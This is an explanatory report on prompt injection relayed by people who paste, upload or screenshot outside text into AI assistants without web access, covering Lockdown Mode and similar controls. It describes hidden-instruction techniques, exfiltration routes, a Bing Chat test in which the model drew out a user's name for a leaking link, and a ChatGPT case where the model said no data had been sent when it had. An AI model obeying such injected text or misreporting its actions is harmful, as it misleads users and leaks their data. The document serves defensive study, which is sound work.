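# Humans as relays for injected instructions when AI assistants are cut off from the web

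## What it means for a person to relay an injected instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. A third party writes text that the model is given as material, such as a web page to summarise, and the model treats part of it as an instruction. AI assistants now read web pages for their users, so some organisations protect themselves by switching off the assistant's live web access and other outside connections. OpenAI offers such a restriction for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. People using a restricted assistant can still copy text from their browsers and inboxes, and they still want help with what they find there.

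Suppose a purchasing officer has to compare three offers for industrial pumps. The assistant has no web access, so the officer copies all the text from a supplier's product page into the chat and asks for a summary of price, delivery and certification. In white text on the page's white background, the supplier has hidden an instruction for any AI system to describe the pump as fully certified and leave out the delivery surcharge. The officer pastes this instruction along with everything else, and it appears in the chat as ordinary text. The resulting summary is fluent but wrong on both points, and the officer forwards it to the manager who will choose the pump.

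The case is invented, but the model's part in it is realistic. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) planted instructions in synthetic industrial documents, including suppliers' offers, and gave the documents to five language models as text. Instructions hidden inside the document took effect in 57.0% of trials. When trials with the instruction at the end of the prompt are included, the rate was 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model. In one procurement trial, the Claude model flagged an instruction to change the quoted price to one cent and reported the true total of $11,040. But instructions to falsify a fact, which is what the pump supplier wants, succeeded against it 45% of the time. These figures show what can happen to a pasted offer, but not how many real offers contain such instructions.

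### Why a model takes material for instructions

The weakness is easier to understand by comparison with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a website form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent fix. A model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from a single sequence containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and the pasted page. A sentence phrased as a command can therefore change the prediction no matter who wrote it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's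 system to approve the candidate.

Developers can partly remedy this by marking off the material, training the model to rank real instructions above anything in the material that resembles one, or scanning for known attacks. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly attributes indirect attacks to the merging of data and instruction channels.

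If that diagnosis is right, the supplier's line works because it is in the sequence, and how it got there matters less. Switching off the web connection therefore blocks one route for injected instructions without fixing the weakness.

A filter cannot identify an injected instruction from its wording alone. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a request to send the completed report to a certain address. A user who wants a summary expects the model to treat that request as content, so for that user it is an injected instruction. If the user has instead asked the model to carry out the document's instructions, the request is a legitimate command and the user expects the model to send the report.

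### Direct, indirect and user-driven injection

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) credits the programmer Simon Willison with coining the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Researchers at the company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI that May, according to *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024). In the early cases, users typed overrides into a chatbot to see what it would do. This is direct prompt injection, which NIST defines as an attack by the system's primary user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read, and the user is often the one harmed. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) frames the wrong as one of authority. A web page's author may decide what the page contains but has no right to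 redefine the task of a reader's assistant.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained, or instructed by its developer, to refuse. People often confuse the two, but the researchers point out that an injected instruction may need no jailbreak if the model would do the task anyway. For example, leaving a surcharge out of a summary is ordinary editing, so the model has no obvious reason to refuse.

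*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect injection and sorted its delivery methods into four categories. With passive delivery, the attacker plants the text on a website or in a code repository and waits for a model to retrieve it. With active delivery, the attacker sends it, for example in an email that a mail assistant will process. User-driven delivery relies on tricking a person into entering it. The fourth category, hidden delivery, concerns concealment and can accompany any of the others. It covers instructions inside images, encoded text, and a small instruction that makes the model fetch a larger one. A model with no outside connection cannot fetch the larger instruction, so whatever a person pastes must contain the whole attack.

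User-driven delivery is the category that matters most when an assistant is cut off from the web. Greshake and colleagues illustrate it with an exploit, public by 2023, in which a website inserted a prompt into the text a visitor copied, and with posts that dare people to try a prompt in a language they cannot read. Rossi and colleagues define the category more narrowly, as seemingly innocent prompts that attackers share and unwary users copy into a model. They still classify it as indirect injection, although the user enters the prompt. Watson and colleagues add the example of teachers who put odd instructions in white text into an assignment to catch students who give it to a chatbot.

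The student and the purchasing officer believe they are only handing over material. Someone who tries the foreign-language prompt knows it is an instruction but misunderstands it. All three deliver a request they would not have made themselves.

### Who counts as a human relay

A human relay is a person who gives a model an injected instruction that someone else wrote, without intending the model to follow it.

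This fits awkwardly into the usual classification. Chang and colleagues exclude direct user instructions from indirect injection because those instructions define the task. That works well for an agent that fetches its own pages, since the user's words and the page's words arrive separately. When a user pastes the text, they arrive together, so the supplier's line is part of the user's message even though a third party wrote it. It is better to classify the line by its author, because that identifies who is attacking whom, but a computer system can usually detect only where the line appears. David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is attractive, but pasting undermines it because the system treats the supplier's text as if it came from a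 trusted employee.

A user who attacks the model on purpose calls for a different response. The responses NIST lists for direct attacks include monitoring users and banning those whose intentions appear malicious. Banning the purchasing officer would punish a victim and leave the supplier's page online.

An insider who leaks on purpose is not a relay either. They need no injected instruction and can photograph the screen, so the assistant's web access hardly matters. An insider can, however, write an injected instruction. Chang et al. describe an attacker inside an organisation who emails one to a coworker, whose system treats the email as trusted because it came from an internal address. If the coworker pasted that email into an assistant without web access, the coworker would be the relay.

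Carelessness is also different, because no attacker is involved when an employee pastes customer records into a chatbot. The security foundation OWASP lists this as a separate risk, sensitive information disclosure, and ranks it second after prompt injection in the August 2026 list covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

A person can relay an injected instruction inward, by pasting, uploading or retyping it into the model, or outward, by carrying out or passing on what a steered model tells them, for instance by opening a link or running a command. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant, and showed how a model might set up the outward step. Their injected text gave the model the goal of obtaining the user's real name without arousing suspicion, but no script. A researcher playing the user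 asked about the weather. The chatbot replied, then asked about the user's plans for the next day and their job. On learning that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to a supposed private community, with a personal code made from that name. Clicking the link would exfiltrate the name, that is, send this private data to the attacker. Because the researchers played the victim themselves, the test shows that the model could improvise the lure but not how many people would click.

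There is some reason to think people would be less wary of an instruction that comes through their assistant than of a phishing email. *Are You Sure?* (2026) calls this kind of attack "agent-mediated deception" and argues that delegation changes what people check for. Someone who gets an unexpected email wonders whether it is safe, while someone who has given an assistant a task mainly wants to know whether the task is done. The purchasing officer relays in both directions, pasting the page into the assistant and forwarding the summary.

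### Two versions of the displacement claim

Displacement means that a blocked attack or habit reappears by another route. There are two versions of this objection to cutting an assistant off from the web, and whether the restriction is worth having depends on which one is right.

The strong claim is that cutting an assistant off from the web only moves the risk, because people bring in by hand the injected instructions it would otherwise have fetched, leaving the organisation about as exposed as before. The weaker claim is that people reintroduce some of the risk this way, so the restriction achieves less than it appears to.

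A little notation makes the gap clear. Let W be the expected harm from injected instructions that arrived through the connections now switched off. Let H₀ be the expected harm from instructions that people carried in by hand before the change, and H₁ the same harm afterwards. The displaced share is then

D = (H₁ − H₀) / W

The strong version is that D is close to 1, while the weak version is only that D is above 0. Subtracting H₀ matters because people pasted text into assistants long before anyone switched off web access. If an organisation finds an injected instruction in a pasted document a month after the change, it has found a human relay but hasn't yet shown displacement, since the employee might have pasted the same document anyway.

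The weak version is very likely true almost everywhere, since one extra hostile paste is enough to make it true, so it is little help in deciding whether to keep the restriction. The strong version would be a good reason to drop the restriction, but it would take a lot of evidence to establish, since copying by hand would have to do as much damage as an automatic channel did. D could even exceed 1 if models followed pasted instructions more readily than fetched ones, or if frustrated staff moved to AI tools the organisation has not allowed.

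Which version is nearer the truth depends on five quantities:

- how much outside text people still bring in;
- how much of it contains an injected instruction that survives the trip;
- how often nobody notices the instruction or its effect in time;
- how often the model obeys, which researchers report as the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected instruction asks;
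- how much harm follows when it does.

Roughly speaking these multiply, so a very low value for any one of them keeps hand-carried harm low.

Some early evidence favours the weak version. Khodayari and Acharya (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that about 70% of the instructions planted in web pages are in parts that a browser does not display, such as comments and metadata. Someone who copies the visible page should leave most of those behind, though someone who saves the page and uploads the file may include them. The potential harm should also be smaller, because a cut-off assistant has fewer tools, and David C puts the worst case of an injection at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

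Khodayari and Acharya, by contrast, collected instructions and report that models seldom complied with them, with a maximum of 8% for smaller models reading plain text. Keeping the page's structure lowered compliance further, but pasting into a chat box often strips that structure out. The 8% is also limited reassurance, because an instruction written for a particular kind of document and task may succeed far more often than the average stray line on the web, as the 57.0% that Watson and colleagues measured suggests.

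Human vigilance is harder to judge. Chang and colleagues distinguish between a reviewer's ability to see an instruction and to understand it. An encoded string in the middle of a page is visible but means nothing to most readers, so an employee who reads pasted text carefully can still miss the instruction. Rossi and colleagues chose not to test indirect injections, partly because testing the user-driven kind would require participants who did not know the test's purpose.

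Incident counts will not settle the question either. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although recorded incidents alone would not have put it in the top ten. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop these attacks, so few clean cases reach public databases. Relayed instructions are probably even harder to count, because a summary that omits a surcharge looks like an ordinary model error and the network log contains no hostile connection.

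## What switching off web access removes and what it leaves

A web connection brings text to an assistant, some of it written by strangers. It also sends out requests, which can carry private data to whoever runs the server. Providers often restrict the two directions separately, so an assistant "without web access" may still be able to read web pages but not send anything out. An organisation has to list the routes in both directions to know what a restriction has changed.

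### Listing the routes

The list is best built from the assistant's features, because one settings screen rarely controls them all. For each feature, the list can record whether anyone outside the organisation can write something that reaches the model through it, and whether anything the model produces can reach someone outside.

People easily overlook that reading a web page also sends data out. To open a page, the assistant sends the page's address to a server, and an injected instruction can tell the model to add a customer's name or a password to that address. An attacker who owns the server can then read the added data in its log. Browsing can therefore both bring in injected instructions and leak data, and so can an app that looks things up on another company's server.

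A list of these routes is more useful if it also records who can use each one and who can reopen it. The model can browse by itself, but a person has to paste text into the chat. An administrator may have closed one route for everyone, while any user can reopen another with a click. Each entry also needs a date, because providers change these settings.

### Lockdown Mode as a worked case

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives, and as unnecessary for most people. On 4 June, OpenAI began offering the mode to personal accounts and to self-serve Business accounts, which small firms set up themselves. In a managed workspace, where an organisation runs its members'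 accounts, an administrator applies the mode by creating a restricted role and assigning people to it.

The table below lists the main routes, all of which are open before the restriction unless someone has already closed them. The last column follows OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page as of December 2026.

| Route | Outside text in | Data out | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Yes | Yes, in the request | Cached pages only |
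| Deep research, which reads many sites to write a report | Yes | Yes, in the requests | Off |
| Agent mode, which operates websites for the user | Yes | Yes | Off |
| File downloads by ChatGPT | Yes | Yes, in the request | Off |
| Images from the web | Yes | Yes, in the request | ChatGPT may not retrieve or show them |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, an editing workspace | Yes | Yes | Users cannot approve it |
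| Apps on personal and self-serve Business accounts | Yes | Yes | No live access or write actions where these conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in managed workspaces | Yes | Yes | The administrator decides |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, with network access | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Text the user pastes | Yes | No | Unchanged |
| Files the user uploads | Yes | No | Unchanged |
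| Memory of earlier chats | Yes, if an earlier chat contained it | No | Unchanged |
| Shared conversations | Yes, when opening someone else's | Yes, when sharing one's own | Unchanged |
| The user acting on an answer | No | Yes | Outside the setting's control |

A cached page (first row) is a copy that OpenAI already holds, so reading it sends no live request outside the company's network, and an attacker's server receives nothing. The model still reads the page's text, including any instruction hidden in it when OpenAI made the copy. OpenAI says that it designed the mode to help prevent the "final stage" of exfiltration, and that injected instructions can still arrive in cached pages and uploaded files and affect an answer.

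This makes displacement harder to measure. If a false summary comes from a cached page, the restriction did not prevent that harm, and no person relayed the page to the assistant. An organisation should therefore check whether the page came from the cache before attributing the error to text an employee pasted.

The cache also affects what people will want to paste. According to VPNCentral's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Limits Web Access*, cached search may miss new pages and work poorly on pages that change constantly or require a login, so it is poorly suited to checking prices. The purchasing officer comparing pumps needs current prices, perhaps from a supplier's customer portal. If the cache has no usable copy, the obvious way to get the page's text into the chat is to paste it.

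The rules for apps depend on the kind of account. In June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that personal accounts could still use connectors that work from data already synced to OpenAI, but that the mode blocked live access and write actions. In a managed workspace, the mode does not automatically disable every app, and the administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow.

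OpenAI advises those administrators against allowing any action in an untrusted app, and against allowing write actions in a trusted app if an attacker might see their effect. For example, if the assistant can add comments to an order-tracking system that suppliers can also read, injected instructions could make it reveal one supplier's confidential price to another in a comment, without making a web request. OpenAI considers read actions in trusted apps a less risky way for data to leave, but they can give the assistant the private data that an attacker wants.

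Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, so a developer may have a restricted chat assistant and a connected coding assistant under the same account. Personal and self-serve Business users can also turn the mode off for a single chat. An account that shows the setting as on may therefore include chats that ran without it.

### Why designers close the exit

The argument for switching off web access assumes that some injected instructions will always succeed. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which agrees with David C's diagnosis. A designer can still try to ensure that a model following injected instructions has no means of stealing data.

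Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that stealing data through an AI assistant requires three things. The assistant must have access to private data, read text that an attacker could control, and be able to send data out. People want each of these ordinary features, but when one assistant has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction to collect the data and send it off. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect such instructions, and remarks that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

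Meta turned a similar analysis into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with an instruction to forward the inbox to the attacker. A designer can block this attack at any of the three points. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or run in a test environment with no real inbox. It could also read everything but send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. This last design resembles Lockdown Mode because the assistant may still process hostile text alongside private data, but it can't freely send that data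 out.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as sending data. A steered agent can do serious damage without stealing anything, for example by deleting a supplier's records. Lockdown Mode removes much of the ability to change things by disabling agent mode, but any write actions an administrator has left enabled remain available.

Of the three conditions, the exit is usually the one that can be removed with the least loss of usefulness. An assistant with no private data can't help much with private work, and one that reads only trusted text can't summarise a stranger's offer. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode for this reason and because its mechanisms are deterministic. Ordinary software blocks the request, so the block doesn't depend on an AI model that an attacker might persuade. Willison also inferred that ChatGPT's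 default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt at exfiltration.

### What an open connection permits

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured what can happen when an agent can send data to the web. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and put an invented secret in its context, the text the model works from. In every run the user asked only for a summary of a web page, which the software fetched automatically. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to an address the researchers controlled. They varied whether the instruction appeared in the page's title, description, body or link text, whether the page loaded directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret whole or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

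At least one request reached the researchers' collection server in 423 of the 480 attack runs, or 88%. When the instruction asked for the secret in one piece, 238 of 240 runs produced such a request. Splitting the secret made the task harder for the model, and the number fell to 185 of 240. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user looked harmless, so someone checking only the summaries would have missed those attacks. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with benign pages.

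A follow-up with 30 runs per defence is more relevant to the decision to restrict access. A warning in the system prompt never to follow instructions from web content reduced the number of runs that leaked the secret from 30 to 20. Marking the page's text as untrusted data made no difference. With both measures together, 17 runs still leaked. The researchers then let the agent contact only domains on an approved list. The model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the software blocked it every time.

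The 88% from *Silent Egress* should not be applied to other assistants. Lan and colleagues tested only one model, and they deliberately favoured the attacker by leaving the secret in plain view and using a minimal system prompt. They suggest that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they use tools more reliably and follow instructions better. But in Watson and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model of the same size obeyed far more often than a Claude Sonnet model. Those tests involved no network requests, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to think 88% is near the upper end of the range across assistants.

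Larger commercial systems are still vulnerable. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. LLMBase's *OpenAI Prompt Injection Defenses Use Social Engineering Framework* (2026) reports that one example, disguised as a message about a company restructuring, succeeded 50% of the time.

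All these rates assume that the model has already read a hostile page. Estimating W, the harm that the switched-off connections would have let in, would require multiplying by how often that happens and by what the stolen data is worth. The result for the approved list should apply to other models better than the 88% does, because the block does not depend on the model's judgement. The block's weak point is the list. Lan and colleagues chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on it, and they warn that a real attacker might use a compromised site that the organisation trusts.

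### Whether removing one condition is enough

If theft needs all three conditions, removing any one of them prevents it, but it is hard to be sure the condition is gone. Willison calls the ways a tool might send data out "almost limitless", and researchers have repeatedly found routes that were missing from the official list.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an outbound channel in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had documented that environment as unable to make direct outbound requests, but a supporting network service still let data through. The attack could begin with the user pasting in a prompt that a website might advertise as a productivity tip or a way to unlock paid features. The user would then have relayed the malicious instructions, and data could be stolen without the assistant browsing the web. In a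 demonstration with a customised medical assistant, the researchers asked whether the uploaded data had been sent anywhere. ChatGPT said it had not, although their server had received the patient's identity and the medical assessment. OpenAI completed the fix on 20 February 2026.

Researchers at Check Point found a way around Lockdown Mode through another feature of the application, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). Another flaw, covered in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, allowed data to pass between accounts until OpenAI fixed it too. The restriction is still useful, because finding an unknown flaw is much harder than asking the model to open a web address. But there may be other ways out that have not yet been found,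 and OpenAI does not guarantee that there are none.

A person can also give data a way out when the assistant has no web access. Willison counts a link offered to the user among the ways out, and the link in Greshake and colleagues' test of Bing Chat, which contained the user's name, worked this way. An employee who copies such a link from a restricted chat into an ordinary browser sends the request from a program that Lockdown Mode doesn't govern. In *Silent Egress*, the agent had web access, and the user only had to ask for a summary for the attack to work. Without that access, an attacker relying on a pasted instruction needs the employee to bring the text in and then carry the data out. The attack can fail at either step, so the restriction still offers some protection even when people relay instructions.

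Meta's rule applies within a session, and Meta allows an agent's permissions to change during one if the order is safe. For example, an agent may research on the open web without private data, then permanently lose outside communication before it opens internal systems. A user who switches Lockdown Mode off halfway through a chat could do the reverse. If the chat already contains confidential figures and pasted text with hostile instructions, restoring outside communication would give those instructions a way to send the figures out. Starting a new chat would be safer, although memory may carry something over.

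Some attacks can do harm without private data or an outside connection. The pump supplier, for example, wants a false summary. Meta says its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response.

For some work, it may be better to remove the private data and keep the web. Meta describes a research assistant that browses freely in an isolated browser, with no logged-in accounts and little private information beyond the user's request. The purchasing officer could use it to compare public offers and would have less reason to paste anything. A false certificate could still mislead the officer, but a model steered by injected instructions would have little private data to leak. This protection fails if the officer adds the company's confidential budget to the chat to get a better recommendation.

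### Comparable settings from Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft gives administrators a policy called "Allow web search in Copilot" for its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the related Copilot Chat. They can allow web search in both, disable it in both, or disable it only in Copilot's Work mode, which draws on the organisation's files and messages. According to Microsoft, web search is generally on by default, except in its cloud for US government customers. Where administrators allow web search, users can turn it on or off themselves.

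Even with web search on, Copilot sends only a query of a few words to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, after removing the identifiers of the user and the organisation. A confidential document can still influence those words. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks whether another company has announced a policy like the one in an internal strategy paper, and the query includes the paper's main theme, clean energy. Switching search off stops that small disclosure and keeps web results out of the answer, but Copilot can still read the organisation's email, which can include messages from outsiders.

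Anthropic divides the controls for its assistant, Claude, differently. Organisation owners can turn off network access for the code that Claude runs, or limit it to package managers, the services programmers use to download standard software components. The package-manager option is the default. An exception like this should have its own line in the list of routes, because InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures along outbound paths it had permitted.

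The switch for code's network access also does not control web search. In its March 2026 instructions for Cowork, an agent for office tasks, Anthropic warned that owners have to turn off web search separately. If an owner changed only the first setting, the assistant could still search the web, and an employee would not need to paste in a page that the search could find.

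## How hidden instructions get into what people copy and upload

Whether an injected instruction reaches an assistant without web access depends on where the attacker put it and how the person moves the text. For example, copying a paragraph from a web page leaves the page's code behind, while uploading a Word file brings in everything in the file.

### A page that changes what people copy

When a visitor copies text from a web page, the browser notifies the page, and a script on the page can change the text before it reaches the clipboard. The visitor may then paste something other than what they selected, which most people don't expect. In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (2023), the software engineer Roman Samoilenko turned this browser feature into an attack.

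When a visitor copies text from the attacker's page, a script adds an instruction to it. The visitor pastes both into ChatGPT. The instruction tells the model to end its answer with a one-pixel transparent image from the attacker's server and to write part of the conversation into the image's address. At that time ChatGPT's web version fetched such images automatically, so the visitor's browser sent the stolen text to the attacker as soon as the answer appeared, without the visitor clicking on anything.

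In one demonstration, the user asked ChatGPT to correct a short login program, and the image request sent the corrected code, including the password, to the server. Another version of the instruction told the model to add the pixel to every later answer in the chat, so the server received each new question.

The attack was unreliable. ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, and Samoilenko found that an instruction that had worked might fail the next time. The earlier conversation and the instruction's position in the pasted text also affected the result. Recent messages and code were easy to steal, but asking specifically for passwords or access keys rarely worked. When the service was slow, a user might notice something odd as the answer appeared. Samoilenko advised people to look over what they had copied and to keep sensitive data out of the chat.

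Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported the image leak in early April 2023, but OpenAI's first fix did not appear until that December. His post *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes the fix. Before displaying an image, the web version of ChatGPT now checked with an OpenAI server whether the address was safe. The iPhone app did not yet have this check, and the check had gaps. Rehberger tried 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed, which was enough to send out the word "hi", one letter per request.

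OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. ChatGPT now automatically loads only addresses that an independent web crawler has already found in public, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The crawler should not have found an address that contains part of someone's chat, so ChatGPT either looks elsewhere or warns the user first. Rehberger thinks small leaks are still possible if a different public address stands for each letter. As he understands it, ChatGPT also trusts any address in the user's own message for the rest of the chat. If so, an address inside pasted text may be trusted too.

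The image leak therefore mostly no longer works, and Lockdown Mode also stops ChatGPT from retrieving or showing web images. The first half of Samoilenko's attack still works, because the page changes the copied text in the user's browser before ChatGPT is involved. Adding the instruction at the end may help the attacker. In Watson and colleagues' tests, instructions at the end of the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time, compared with 57.0% for those hidden inside the document. If a user types a question and pastes the copied text below it, the attacker's instruction is at the end of the prompt.

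*Attack Techniques* (text/plain, 2024) describes sites that put a command on the clipboard when the page loads, without the visitor copying anything, and then persuade the visitor to paste it into a trusted program.

### White text, PDF layers and invisible characters

The pump supplier from the first section used white text on a white background. This works because the copied characters are the same whatever their colour, and very small text works for the same reason. A user who pastes the text can notice the hidden line, because a chat box normally shows all text in its own colour and size, but a user who uploads the file does not see the text displayed this way.

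A PDF can store text separately from what the reader sees. A scanned contract, for instance, often consists of a picture of each page with an invisible layer of text on top, which lets people search and copy the words. An attacker can put different words in that layer. Someone who copies a paragraph gets the text in the layer, as does software that extracts the file's text.

An attacker can also use the many invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 Unicode control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a data file, and found 130 that left no visible trace. Other programs may display some of them. One obsolete group, the "tag" characters, has a counterpart for each character on an ordinary English keyboard, so an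 attacker can write a whole sentence that almost no font will display.

These characters usually survive copying and pasting. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026) describes a tool that lets teachers hide a message in an assignment. The researchers put a hidden message through common programs, copied it out as a student would, and checked whether every character was still there. The full message survived in at least 95% of trials with Word, Google Docs, PDF text, Gmail, Outlook and Slack. X and some versions of Apple's Notes app removed it, and so did retyping or paraphrasing the assignment.

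A hidden message can survive copying or uploading without affecting the model. In trials up to the end of July 2026, Aiersilan and colleagues found that Claude, Gemini and Grok models obeyed the hidden message every time. The latest GPT-5 models never did, probably because ChatGPT removes the hidden characters before the model sees them. But in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) found that five OpenAI and Anthropic models followed hidden text in at most 1.1% of cases when they had no tools and no hint that it was present.

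The tasks may explain much of the difference. In their message, Aiersilan and colleagues asked for a reminder and a code phrase around an otherwise normal answer. Graves asked the model to replace the correct answer to a trivia question with a wrong one, and did not count an answer that gave both as a success. Only Graves's instruction conflicts with the user's question. An instruction to leave out a surcharge probably falls in between.

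Graves also found that the ability to run code mattered, because models can use it to decode the characters. Models with a code tool but no hint followed the hidden text in up to 11% of cases. When they also had decoding instructions, the rate reached 98–100% in the most susceptible combinations. An assistant without web access may still be able to run code, so cutting off the web does not guarantee the safest condition Graves tested.

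Products also change quickly. When Aiersilan and colleagues tested newer models in August 2026, Grok 4.5 and two Gemini models still obeyed the hidden instructions every time, but Claude Opus 5 warned the user that the message contained them and said it had not acted on them. An organisation that relies on filtering or warnings should therefore test the exact product its staff use, and retest it after updates.

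### Instructions in screenshots and other images

A screenshot contains only what was on the screen, so it leaves out invisible characters and text in exactly the same colour as its background. Very faint text can still get through. Chaikin and Sahib showed this in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* in October 2025, using Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant. Both work for Brave, which makes a rival browser. They put faint light-blue instructions on a yellow background, where a person would hardly notice them. When the user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The model then used the browser's tools as the attacker had instructed.

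A cut-off assistant lacks those browser tools, so that last step would fail. But if it can read images, it may still take in the faint text and give a false answer.

According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers at Cisco found that slight changes to an image can make tiny or blurred text readable to a model while it remains illegible to people. This is a greater concern when someone uploads the attacker's original image, because a screenshot may resize or compress the picture, which could undo the changes.

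### Prompts that people are urged to try

People share prompts for drafting contracts or checking spreadsheets, and some are so long that few users read them to the end. An attacker can share a useful prompt with an extra instruction in it, and the user will paste it willingly. One version of the image leak only required the victim to submit a prompt that the attacker had supplied, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has fixed a potentially serious ChatGPT flaw*.

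Retyping does not help here, because it removes invisible characters and the harmful part is in the visible words. A warning to look for hidden text does not help much either.

A link can also contain a prompt in its address, as Olejnik shows for Perplexity's search service. When a user opens the link, the service treats the prompt as the user's own request. If an assistant cut off from the web accepts such links, an employee could relay an injected instruction by clicking one, without copying anything.

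### One planted line in an uploaded document

An attacker may not need to hide the instruction if the document is long. In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) put an instruction as a single line of ordinary text in the middle of a harmless Word document. They uploaded it to seven AI services through their normal websites and asked for something generic, such as a summary. They needed no special formatting because most services convert uploaded files to plain text.

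They tried four kinds of instruction, each labelled as a system instruction:

- **Task suppression:** claim that a format problem prevents the service from processing the document.
- **Output substitution:** reply only with an unrelated sentence about the weather.
- **Behavioural redirection:** recommend a website instead of summarising.
- **Framing manipulation:** describe the document as outdated and mostly useless, however good it seems.

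Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four kinds of hidden instruction. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted the first two but followed the redirection and the framing. Perplexity followed only the framing, and Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT with GPT-4o resisted all four. Altogether, 15 of the 28 combinations of service and instruction succeeded. Framing worked on five of the seven services, more than any other kind of instruction. It is also the hardest for a user to notice, because an unfavourable summary of a supplier's offer looks like an opinion, while an unexpected sentence about the weather is obviously wrong.

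Lian and colleagues then extended the redirection attack. A user mentioned a database password in a chat with Grok 3 and later uploaded a document containing instructions for the model to find any secrets in the conversation and put them in a web link. Grok recommended a site for more information and gave a link that contained the password. As in the Bing Chat test, the user would still have to click the link.

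The results are only a rough guide to how often such attacks succeed. The researchers recorded each combination as a success or failure, though Kimi sometimes answered identical tests differently. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may do better. But the test lines were crude. GPT-4o resisted all four, yet in Watson and colleagues' experiments it followed 55.8% of injected instructions overall and every instruction to falsify a fact. Models seem to find it much harder to recognise an injected line that reads like a correction to the document than one that tells them to abandon their task.

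### What survives each way of moving text

The table shows which instructions can reach the assistant by each method. The entries for invisible characters are based on Aiersilan and colleagues' tests. Most of the others follow from how browsers and documents store text, but individual products may behave differently. "Saving the page" means saving a web page as an HTML file, which contains the page's code, and then uploading it.

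| Where the instruction is | Copying text | Uploading the original file | Saving the page | Taking a screenshot | Retyping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | Yes, if selected | Yes | Yes | Yes, if in the picture | Only if the person types it |
| Technical headers sent with a web page | No | Does not apply | No | No | No |
| Page comments and metadata | No | Does not apply | Yes, unless the product removes them | No | No |
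| White or tiny text | Yes, if selected | Yes | Yes | Only if some contrast remains | No |
| Page text that the browser is told not to display | Usually no | Does not apply | Yes, unless the product removes it | No | No |
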